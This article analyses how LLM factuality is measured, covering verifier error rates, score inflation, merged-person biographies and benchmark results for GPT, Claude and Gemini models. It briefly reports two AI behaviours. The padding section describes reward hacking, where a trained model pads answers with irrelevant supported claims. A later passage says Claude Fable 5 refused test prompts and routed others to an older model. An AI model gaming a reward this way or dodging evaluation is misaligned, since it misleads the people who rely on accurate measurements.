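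*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026), a reproducibility study, contains the newest audit. Two of its authors labelled the same 300 claims from VeriScore without seeing its verdicts, and judged that 24 of them were not claims. The two annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time, while VeriScore agreed with their consensus 84% of the time. VeriScore's figure is probably higher because the consensus leaves out every claim on which the annotators differed, and those were presumably the hardest. VeriScore matched one annotator on 80% of claims and the other on 75%, about as often as they matched each other. HalluHard's figures may look better than they should for the same reason.

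### High agreement, few errors caught

These figures are all agreement rates, and a nearly useless checker can still have a high agreement rate. If people judge 80% of claims to be supported, a program that accepts every claim will agree with them 80% of the time.

*ElementCheck* therefore reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported sentences that a tool accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. On 5,020 sentences whose claims people had labelled, SAFE scored 53% to 59%, depending on where the sentences came from. SAFE ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and the researchers had to convert its verdicts on claims into verdicts on sentences, which may have lowered its accuracy.

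In the paper's own experiments, for example, GPT-4o-mini judged each sentence once, against ten search results. It accepted 95% of the supported sentences and rejected only 16% of the unsupported ones, yet its plain accuracy was 79%. The published figures imply that about 81% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have done slightly better. Adding a targeted second search for doubtful sentences raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%, but plain accuracy rose by less than 3 points, so anyone choosing a tool by that measure would hardly notice the improvement.

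### Why rankings can survive bad verdicts

Min and colleagues recommend two verifiers, one built on ChatGPT and the other on an open-weight model. The ChatGPT verifier was clearly better at spotting individual unsupported claims, but the overall score it gave ChatGPT's biographies was 7 points too high, while the open-weight verifier's score was off by less than half a point. The ChatGPT verifier's mistakes were mostly claims it accepted but should have rejected. The open-weight verifier made more mistakes, but it wrongly rejected claims as well as wrongly accepting them, so the errors cancelled out in the overall score.

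Suppose 60 of an answer's 100 claims are supported. A verifier that wrongly accepts 8 claims and makes no other mistakes reports 68%. Another that wrongly accepts 15 and wrongly rejects 15 reports the correct 60%, despite making almost four times as many mistakes.

Rankings can survive even when errors do not cancel. Let e be the share of a model's claims that are wrong, c the share of wrong claims that the verifier catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake. The reported error rate r is then

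r = c·e + f·(1 − e) = f + (c − f)·e

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation in terms of accuracy, for any language model that grades answers as right or wrong. If c and f are the same for every model under test, and c is larger than f, then r rises linearly with e. So, given enough claims, the worse model gets the worse score, even if most individual flags are mistaken.

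### Checking a model that is rarely wrong

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 claims from a model that gets 1% of its claims wrong. The verifier catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims, which is very good by the standards of the tests above.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Accepted | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

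The reported error rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged claims are actually wrong. A model that made no errors would still have a reported error rate of 5%, and one that erred on 2% of its claims would have a reported rate of 6.7%. A developer who halved the true error rate from 2% to 1% would therefore see the reported rate fall by only 13%.

The same verifier would give nearly correct totals for a weaker model. Its missed errors and false alarms cancel out when exactly a third of the claims are wrong, and for a model that is wrong half the time it reports an error rate of 47.5%. When Min and colleagues validated FActScore, the three systems had between 29% and 58% of their claims marked unsupported or irrelevant. A verifier that gave nearly correct totals for those systems can be badly wrong about a model with an error rate near 1%, even if it misses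 errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as before.

In principle the bias is easy to remove. Lee and colleagues use a correction that epidemiologists have applied to imperfect medical tests since 1978. In the notation above it is

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

and (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives back the true 1%. But the evaluator has to know f very precisely. Someone who believed that the false-alarm rate was 4% would calculate an error rate of 2.2%, and someone who believed it was 6% would get a negative number. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within half a point takes human labels for about 7,300 correct claims. A sample of 120 leaves an uncertainty of roughly 4 points either way. At the pace of Fan and colleagues' annotators, 7,300 claims would take some 600 hours.

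For a model this accurate, the verifier may be more useful as a filter, with people rechecking the claims it flags. In the example, they would read 585 claims instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 errors.

The correction can also leave models in the wrong order if the verifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose model A errs on 1% of claims and model B on 2%, but A writes about more obscure matters, so the false-alarm rate is 6% for A and 4% for B. If the verifier catches 90% of errors, it flags 6.8% of A's claims and 5.7% of B's, so A ranks below B despite being more accurate. In a real case of such uneven error, the open-weight verifier scored Perplexity AI 10 points too low but was almost exactly right about the other two systems. Min and colleagues suggest that the best verifier depends on how close the text is to human writing, and Perplexity AI often copied its search results.

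Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied how serious this problem can be when language models judge answers to exam questions. He measured each judge by its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, the quantity (c − f) in the formula. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Since the correction divides by this number, a small value magnifies any mismatch between the models. When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from one model's answers and applied them to both, the corrected comparison in one case confidently favoured the worse model. In mathematics, where the judges did better, two models were within half a point of each other, but one judge's raw scores put them almost 5 points apart. These judges graded whole answers from small open-weight models rather than claims with web evidence, so the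 sizes of the errors won't carry over to fact-checking. The same algebra still applies, however, so an evaluator needs human labels for each model in a close comparison.

### True claims that make a false portrait

Checking claims one at a time assumes that a text is true if each of its claims is true. Chiang and Lee (2024) give a counterexample in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, a 2023 open-weight model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer called Dick Hanley and the date of death to an American football figure of the same name. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

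Their alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's Wikipedia page alone. Under D-FActScore, the score for a biography of John Hemming that merged three men fell from 100% to 71%. A biography that openly described two different men named Joseph F. Smith scored 87% on both measures, because readers could tell the men apart.

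Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave the models Wikipedia passages that could cover several people with the same name. With human labels, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for two open-weight models. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT mixed people up much less. The test makes this kind of mistake more likely, and all the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current commercial model merges two people. But any tool that looks up each claim separately still has this scoring flaw, which probably also affects answers that merge companies, court cases or drug trials.

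### Padding

Trivial claims also raise a score. If the extractor added to the Ellingsen reply's 7 checkable claims "Marta Ellingsen was a botanist", "Marta Ellingsen was a scientist" and "Bergen is in Norway", the reply's precision would rise from 71% to 80% with no new information about her.

Amatya and colleagues found many such cases in VeriScore's output. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information on him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore counted the explanation as several supported claims. It also counted bare song titles as claims, and for another biography it counted "was a community leader" twice. Among the models that answered at length, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one supported claim irrelevant to the request.

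Removing irrelevant claims lowered factual precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. Irrelevant claims probably inflate precision by less than this, because a language model did the filtering and only 55% of the claims it removed were irrelevant in the human audit.

Developers who train a model to maximize such a score could teach it to pad its answers with irrelevant but supported claims. Amatya and colleagues say this happened with one of the training methods they tested, whose reward rose with the number of such claims. But 36% of that model's biographies contained them, which is at the bottom of the range for all the models. The data show that padding would raise the reward, but not that this training run increased padding.

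### True claims that fail

The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct claim, usually happens because the retrieved evidence is inadequate. Min and colleagues looked at 30 wrong verdicts by their ChatGPT verifier, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence about the claim. Checking some claims requires a whole page of text or more. For example, to reject the statement that an actor appeared in a certain film, a verifier has to read the actor's full list of films and confirm that it's missing.

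Verdicts based on search snippets are less reliable for technical material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools on deep research reports, which are long syntheses of the scientific literature that a model writes after many searches. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, accepted only 41% of the claims that the benchmark lists as supported, because the support is often spread over a whole paper and the snippets missed it. Its overall accuracy was 56%. In the *ElementCheck* experiment, by contrast, a single check against search results accepted nearly everything. The same kind of tool can therefore overstate a model's accuracy on everyday subjects and understate it on specialist ones.

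More searching does not reliably improve the verdicts. In *ElementCheck*'s single-check setting, doubling the number of search results or adding text from full web pages lowered the share of unsupported sentences that the verifier caught. Zhao and colleagues noticed that SAFE's five searches per claim often return duplicates, and that the extra results can distract the verifier.

Some true claims have no supporting evidence in the sources a tool can search. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support and searched the rest of the web. Three turned out to be true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia page didn't mention. The claims came from ChatGPT in 2023, when most unsupported claims about obscure people were wrong. As models make fewer errors, true claims without evidence should make up a larger share of what the tools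 reject.

In Amatya and colleagues' audit, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which both annotators agreed. Most of the wrongly rejected claims were documented, since the annotators saw search results for each claim and judged that they supported it. VeriScore gave the study's untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, a precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's percentages held for all of those claims, the corrected figure would be about 57%. This estimate is rough because the audited sample was not representative and the percentages exclude the hard cases, where the annotators disagreed.

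When documents are missing, someone who knows the answers can check the text instead. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) had 33 models write his biography and checked each biography himself. He knows without relying on the web that he was born in 1981 and did his doctorate at Rennes. He then tested whether language models could do this checking in his place. Each model judge received one biography and a list of false statements he had found across all the biographies, and had to identify which of them appeared in that biography.

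This is far easier than fact-checking, since the judge only has to match text against a list, but the results still varied widely. The score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of listed errors found, was 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 found 88% of the errors, but about a third of its flags were wrong. With one subject and one biography per model, the differences between the better judges mean little. The gap between 0.29 and 0.93 is too large to dismiss, and is a reason to distrust any evaluation that uses a small, untested verifier to save money.

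### Experts make mistakes too

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the truth. Min and colleagues examined the claims on which their freelancers disagreed and found that about a fifth of the disagreements were plain mistakes, but roughly 70% were open to debate. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor in its title but explains that Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented it. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the article supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor."

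*DeepFact* measures how often specialists are wrong about difficult claims. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level researchers, who each proposed questions in a field where they had published as first author. Models wrote reports on the questions, and the researchers checked sampled claims from the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the items they checked were hidden tests with known answers. Some were true statements with a narrow, confirmed source. Most were sentences from the reports that Huang and colleagues had changed to include a realistic error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect.

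Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Because 120 of the 143 tests contained a planted error, someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The result mainly shows that specialists miss well-made errors in long technical reports. It does not mean that they are wrong about 39% of ordinary claims.

The experts then reviewed their labels in three further rounds. In each round an AI agent checked the same claims, and where it disagreed with the current label, the expert read its evidence and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80%, then 85%, then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the agent alone was right on 73% of the tests, so expert and agent together did better than either did separately. They did better because the experts usually resolved the disagreements correctly. Experts switched four times out of five when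 they had been wrong and the agent right, and they kept their label slightly more often than that when they had been right and the agent wrong.

The original labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three reviews together took the rest. Huang and colleagues also tested their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, on two older human-labelled collections and re-examined the cases where its verdicts differed from the labels. Its estimated accuracy rose from 85% to 95% on one collection and from 82% to 93% on the other. As with SAFE's 76%, the re-examination covered only disagreements, so the estimates could only go up.

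In *DeepFact*'s comparison of tools, DeepFact-Eval scores 83% on the final benchmark, against 59% for the best of the older fact-checking tools. But DeepFact-Eval was also the agent in two of the three review rounds, so its evidence helped shape the labels that now count as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the tendencies of the tools involved, and they plan to have experts recheck theirs periodically. The hidden tests are a safer basis for comparison because their answers were fixed in advance, and no other tool beat DeepFact-Eval on those either.

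### The same answer, scored twice

A tool may give a different score when it is run again, even when the truth is not in dispute. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, and it extracted the same list of claims both times from fewer than half of them. They also used SAFE to score one model twice on 64 prompts. The two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval on the difference from −2 to +5.

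That is large compared with the improvements researchers report. The published *FactAlign* model, which its developers trained to be more factual, beat its starting model by 2.7 points when Amatya and colleagues scored the two together on the same prompts. If the two models had been scored in separate sessions, a gain of that size could have been noise.

Grades for short answers also depended on the judge. When a second language model regraded the replies to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, up to a third of the grades changed. Across the five training methods, the choice of judge, evidence source, K and relevance filter each changed the results more than any method did. The study ran each method only once, on one small model and mostly with less computing power than the original developers used, so it can't show that the methods don't work. But its results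 show that a lead of two or three points means little unless the same tool scored both models on the same prompts in the same session.

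## How accurate are commercial models, with and without web search?

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its best new model, using web search, got about 1% of its claims wrong on two standard sets of factual prompts. In February 2026 Fan and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, also using web search, failed to support about 30% of its claims. These results can both be right because OpenAI counted false statements in answers to mostly encyclopedic questions, while Fan and colleagues asked specialist questions and counted every claim that the cited source didn't back up.

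### The models of 2023 and 2024

The earliest scores are now out of date. In 2023, Min and colleagues tested three systems and found that Wikipedia supported between 42.5% and 71.5% of each system's claims. Perplexity AI, the only one with a search engine, was the most accurate, but more than a quarter of its claims still lacked support.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues tested thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and PaLM 2 families on LongFact and found that larger models generally scored higher. Some of that advantage may come from longer answers, which F1@K rewards. *FactBench*, also from 2024, took its prompts from real conversations with chat models and found that Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion. The larger model made more subjective statements, which the verifier could neither confirm nor refute.

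The difference between the 2023 scores and OpenAI's 2025 rates does not measure progress, because only the 2023 scores count claims without evidence as failures. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gives a rough check on the newer method. Zhao and colleagues found no support for 5% to 10% of the claims in its biographies, and OpenAI's grader later marked 5.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies as false.

### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

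For the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI tested the new models and several older ones on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The table gives the percentage of claims that OpenAI's o3 grader marked false. The rates come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The second chart covers only five of the models.

| Model | LongFact concepts, off | On | LongFact objects, off | On | FActScore biographies, off | On |
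|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 2.3% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | – | 1.3% | – | 6.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | – | 1.1% | – | 5.6% | – |

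The bars in the charts follow the order of the legend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) confirms this for the first five models, because it lists similar no-search rates for each of them by name. The legend's order is the only basis for the gpt-5-main and GPT-4o rows.

Browsing helped most with biographies, cutting o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% and o4-mini's from 37.7% to 5.1%. It made little difference on broad concepts. The biography prompts, from FActScore, deliberately include many obscure people, and a model that can't remember someone's career can look it up. The effect was larger on short questions. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly without the web, and Fan and colleagues report that it reached 95.1% with search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest score a model could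 get.

OpenAI's headline claim that GPT-5 makes about 80% fewer factual errors is based on a comparison with o3, which was unusually inaccurate. On every set of prompts, with or without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made errors less than a fifth as often as o3. But two older OpenAI models were already close to gpt-5-thinking on most of these prompts. Compared with GPT-4o, which was more than a year old, gpt-5-thinking had a 34% lower error rate on biographies and no advantage on LongFact. GPT-4.1 got 0.7% of its claims wrong on concepts and 6.7% on biographies in OpenAI's developer figures.

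Differences of less than a percentage point mean little here, because the two sets of no-search figures that OpenAI published on the same day differ by about a point. The error rate for gpt-5-thinking on biographies is 3.7% in one set and 2.8% in the other, and the rate for o3 on objects is 7.9% and 6.8%. The developer figures come from runs at high reasoning effort, which may explain some of the difference. Without browsing, six of the seven models in the table got between 0.8% and 2.3% of their claims wrong on concepts, so those prompts can no longer distinguish good models from one another.

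The very low reported error rates limit how often the grader can be flagging correct claims as false. If it flags only 0.6% of a model's claims, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.6% of the correct ones. It could still be missing errors, though. If it catches only half of the false claims, a reported 1% means a true rate of about 2%.

GPT-5 probably improved on o3 in long answers by getting better at selecting which facts to include. Results on SimpleQA's short questions suggest that it recalled hardly more facts correctly. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of them correctly, compared with 54% for o3, and its share of wrong answers was only slightly lower, at 40% compared with 46%. In a long answer, though, a model can leave out facts it can't recall. A biography, for example, can omit where the person studied and cover something else.

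OpenAI's test on real ChatGPT conversations gave higher error rates than the standard prompts. Even with browsing, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained an error. That test counted minor errors and used a different grader, so it doesn't prove that ordinary questions are harder. When OpenAI had people judge the same claims, they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people. As with SAFE, inspecting only the disagreements leaves out errors that both the grader and the people missed. The 25% disagreement rate is also much larger than the error rates OpenAI reported from this test, which ran from 4.5% to 12.9% of claims. The absolute rates are therefore rough, but the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is large enough to take seriously.

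### HalluHard: specialist questions with required citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because the leading models had become too good at the older tests. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- Law, 250 questions. Most come from an existing set that other researchers had verified. A language model wrote 50 more from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- Research, 250 questions. GPT-5-mini wrote them from the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.
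- Medicine, 250 questions. GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from clinical guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.
- Programming, 200 questions in Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of keeping a cluster of computers in sync.

Because of the cutoff dates, every model could have been trained on the material. After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up, then another, so each conversation contains three answers. Outside programming, every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, which gave up to 1,500 checked claims per field. In programming they ran all 200 conversations,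 which gave 600 answers.

The table shows the results for the commercial models, all released between August and December 2025. The figures for law, medicine and research are percentages of checked claims, and those for programming are percentages of whole answers. The first column of figures shows the average across the four fields.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
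| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 63.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 62.5 |
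| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |

Without search, even the best of these models failed on about three-quarters of its claims about research and medicine. GPT-5-thinking failed on an average of 64.8% of its claims here, but got about 1% of its LongFact claims wrong. Most of that gap comes from the harder questions, the required citations and the stricter standard. Without search, a model has to recall both a fact and a document that contains it, and recalling the document is often harder.

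The standard is strict enough that a trivial error can count as a failure. The judge rejected one citation because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. Another answer cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that struggling students need encouragement and guiding questions, and added a few sample questions for a physics class. The judge marked the claim unsupported because the sample questions aren't in the book, although human annotators accepted it. The judge also erred in the other direction, for example by accepting a legal claim that went beyond what the court had said. A person who reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims agreed with 94% of those about the reference and 86% of those about the content.

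Small gaps between models call for the same caution as in the GPT-5 data. Fan and colleagues repeated the test for two models at other temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. The averages changed by less than half a point, but the rate in a single field changed by as much as five points. The 6-point lead of GPT-5.2-thinking over Opus 4.5 without search is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are too close to rank.

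The four open-weight models, all from Chinese developers, averaged 76% to 80% without search, about the same as the smaller commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini has no scores with search because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned. The table therefore doesn't show how Google's best product compares with its rivals when they can search, which is how people would use them for research.

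### What search fixes and what it leaves

With search, Opus 4.5's average rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. Opus 4.5 was therefore 6 points worse than GPT-5.2-thinking without search but 8 points better with it.

Almost all of Opus 4.5's improvement came from research and medicine, where its rate fell from about 85% to below 30%. Its rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0% in law but rose from 25.7% to 29.0% in programming. GPT-5.2-thinking had the opposite pattern in those two fields. Search halved its rate in programming, from 32.2% to 15.8%, but its rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Neither rise is big enough to show that search did harm, because changes of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance with 600 programming answers or fewer than 1,500 legal claims. Most of the rise for Opus 4.5 came from Elixir, the least familiar of the four languages, where its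 rate went from 23% to 32% on only about 150 answers. The figures do rule out a large benefit from search in either case.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also published how often the reference itself was wrong or nonexistent. Subtracting those rates from the overall rates gives the share of claims whose reference was real but didn't support them.

| Model, research questions | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Real reference, content unsupported | All failures |
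|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references for both models, but for GPT-5.2-thinking the share of claims with a real source that doesn't support them stayed at about 47%. Without search, a reader could have caught more than a third of GPT-5.2-thinking's failures just by looking for the source. With search, 88% of its failures cite a real document, and the reader has to read it to notice the problem.

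Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to access, since many papers are online chiefly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may therefore have cited a paper after seeing only a snippet or an abstract and filled in the details from memory. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic sources, which are ordinary web pages. So part of Opus 4.5's lead may come from citing pages it could read rather than from reading more carefully, and that kind of accuracy is less useful to a reader who wants the primary literature.

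These results suggest that, contrary to common belief, models with web access can still hallucinate. A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a failure, so the 30% failure rate for Opus 4.5 doesn't mean that 30% of what it wrote was false.

### What OpenAI has reported since GPT-5

The models tested in HalluHard are now about a year old. OpenAI has since released several generations of models and has kept publishing factuality results, but on different prompts from HalluHard's.

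| Model | Prompts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | Designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use | 0.8% of claims wrong, 5.8% of answers with a major error |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Conversations flagged for errors | Claims 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Conversations flagged for errors | Claims 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, answers with an error 3% less frequent |
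| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Conversations flagged for errors | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Conversations flagged for errors | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from a summary of OpenAI's card by Aigazine, a news site. It also lists GPT-5 Thinking as having errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. When that model launched four months earlier, OpenAI reported errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers. No plausible change in the model would cut the rate for claims by three-quarters while raising the rate for answers by half, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grading. The 0.8% for GPT-5.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other figures from the same card.

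From GPT-5.4 on, OpenAI's tests use conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes these conversations as unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. They are useful for testing because the errors bothered users, but they may favour each new model. If some of the errors came from the new model's immediate predecessor, the test includes questions chosen because the predecessor got them wrong, so a new model with the same overall accuracy would score better.

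The GPT-5.5 result is also oddly worded. Claims can be 23% more likely to be correct only if at most 81% were correct before. That is possible for conversations this difficult, but OpenAI may instead have meant that 23% fewer claims were wrong. Either way, users benefited little, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer and the share of answers containing an error hardly changed.

OpenAI also measured how often GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra repeated the specific mistake that a user had reported. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol repeated reported mistakes significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra clearly improved on both measures.

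The hallucination sections of the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra no longer give error rates for LongFact or FActScore prompts, or for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so readers can't use them to extend the GPT-5 table above to these newer models. The flagged conversations are also private, so outsiders can't test Anthropic's or Google's models on them. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

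The alignment sections of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards contain further evidence. OpenAI had the new models regenerate the last reply in a large sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and used an automated judge to look for several kinds of misbehaviour, including making up facts. GPT-5.5 seemed to make up facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects false positives caused by removing personal details from the conversations, presumably because a correct detail looks invented once its source is gone. The rate seems to have risen again with GPT-5.6, though OpenAI notes that it remains very low and that the judge is imprecise for this category. Both increases may well be measurement errors, but this is the closest either card comes to testing factuality on ordinary traffic, and it did not show the improvement that the flagged conversations did.

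*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's 2026 successor to the models in the HalluHard table. The model refused some test prompts and passed others to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench test, this happened with every prompt. A factuality score for Fable 5 could therefore combine results from two models, and an evaluator would have to record which model wrote each answer.

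### Larger and newer models

Larger models made fewer errors in most of these tests. In HalluHard, the average error rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI also found that the larger GPT-5.6 models tended to be more accurate than the smaller ones. But the advantage varies a lot by subject. GPT-5's error rate was 24 points lower than GPT-5-nano's in law but only 2.5 points lower in medicine, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

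Search seems to partly make up for a model's small size. Without browsing, o4-mini got 37.7% of its biography claims wrong, while the larger o3 got 24.2% wrong. With browsing, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than o3 on all three sets of prompts. gpt-5-thinking and its mini version were practically tied, both with and without browsing. These results fit the idea that extra size mostly improves a model's memory for facts. HalluHard can't confirm this, because Fan and colleagues gave search only to the largest models.

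A small test can fail to show any difference between large and small models. Monperrus had 29 models write his biography for the February 2026 version of *MonperrusBench*, and several made no false statements, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap, fast model that was about a year old. A biography without errors is weak evidence of high accuracy. A model that gets 2% of its claims wrong has about a two-in-three chance of writing 20 claims without an error, and a model that writes only a few safe sentences has an even better chance. *MonperrusBench* mainly shows that writing a short biography without errors no longer requires the largest model.

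The trend across generations is weaker than the trend across sizes. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5 by 13 points in HalluHard, and by 11 when both used reasoning. OpenAI reports that each of its 2026 flagship models improved on its predecessor, at least on the flagged conversations. But in 2025 o3 was far less accurate than the older GPT-4o when neither could browse. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5% of claims wrong, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, and that GPT-5.2 then had an error rate lower than either. gpt-5-main was more accurate than GPT-4o on real conversations with browsing, but slightly less accurate on biographies without browsing.

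In those conversations, gpt-5-main made fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o but also somewhat fewer correct ones. Its answers contained about 0.6 wrong claims each, compared with about 1.0 for GPT-4o (calculated from the published rates), and 5.9 correct claims, compared with 6.8. There was hardly any trade-off for gpt-5-thinking, whose answers contained about 0.3 wrong claims and 7.2 correct ones, compared with 1.1 and 7.7 for o3.

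### Obscure subjects

Every study here that varies how obscure the subject is finds more errors on obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found a steep drop in ChatGPT's accuracy in 2023. OpenAI found a milder drop in its 2025 tests without browsing, where all seven models did worse on the FActScore biographies than on LongFact.

Python appears in far more public code than Elixir or Scala, and some models invent things less often in their Python answers. In HalluHard, GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 29% of its Python answers, 62% of its Elixir answers and 63% of its Scala answers. The gap is smaller in better models. For Opus 4.5 without search, the rate was 20% in Python and 23% in Elixir.

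Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. Some concerned real but little-known items, such as artworks shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. The models gave false answers more often about the real items, probably because an obscure painting has left a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one has left none. Users can't easily tell which questions carry this risk, because a question about a little-known paper looks just like one about a famous paper.

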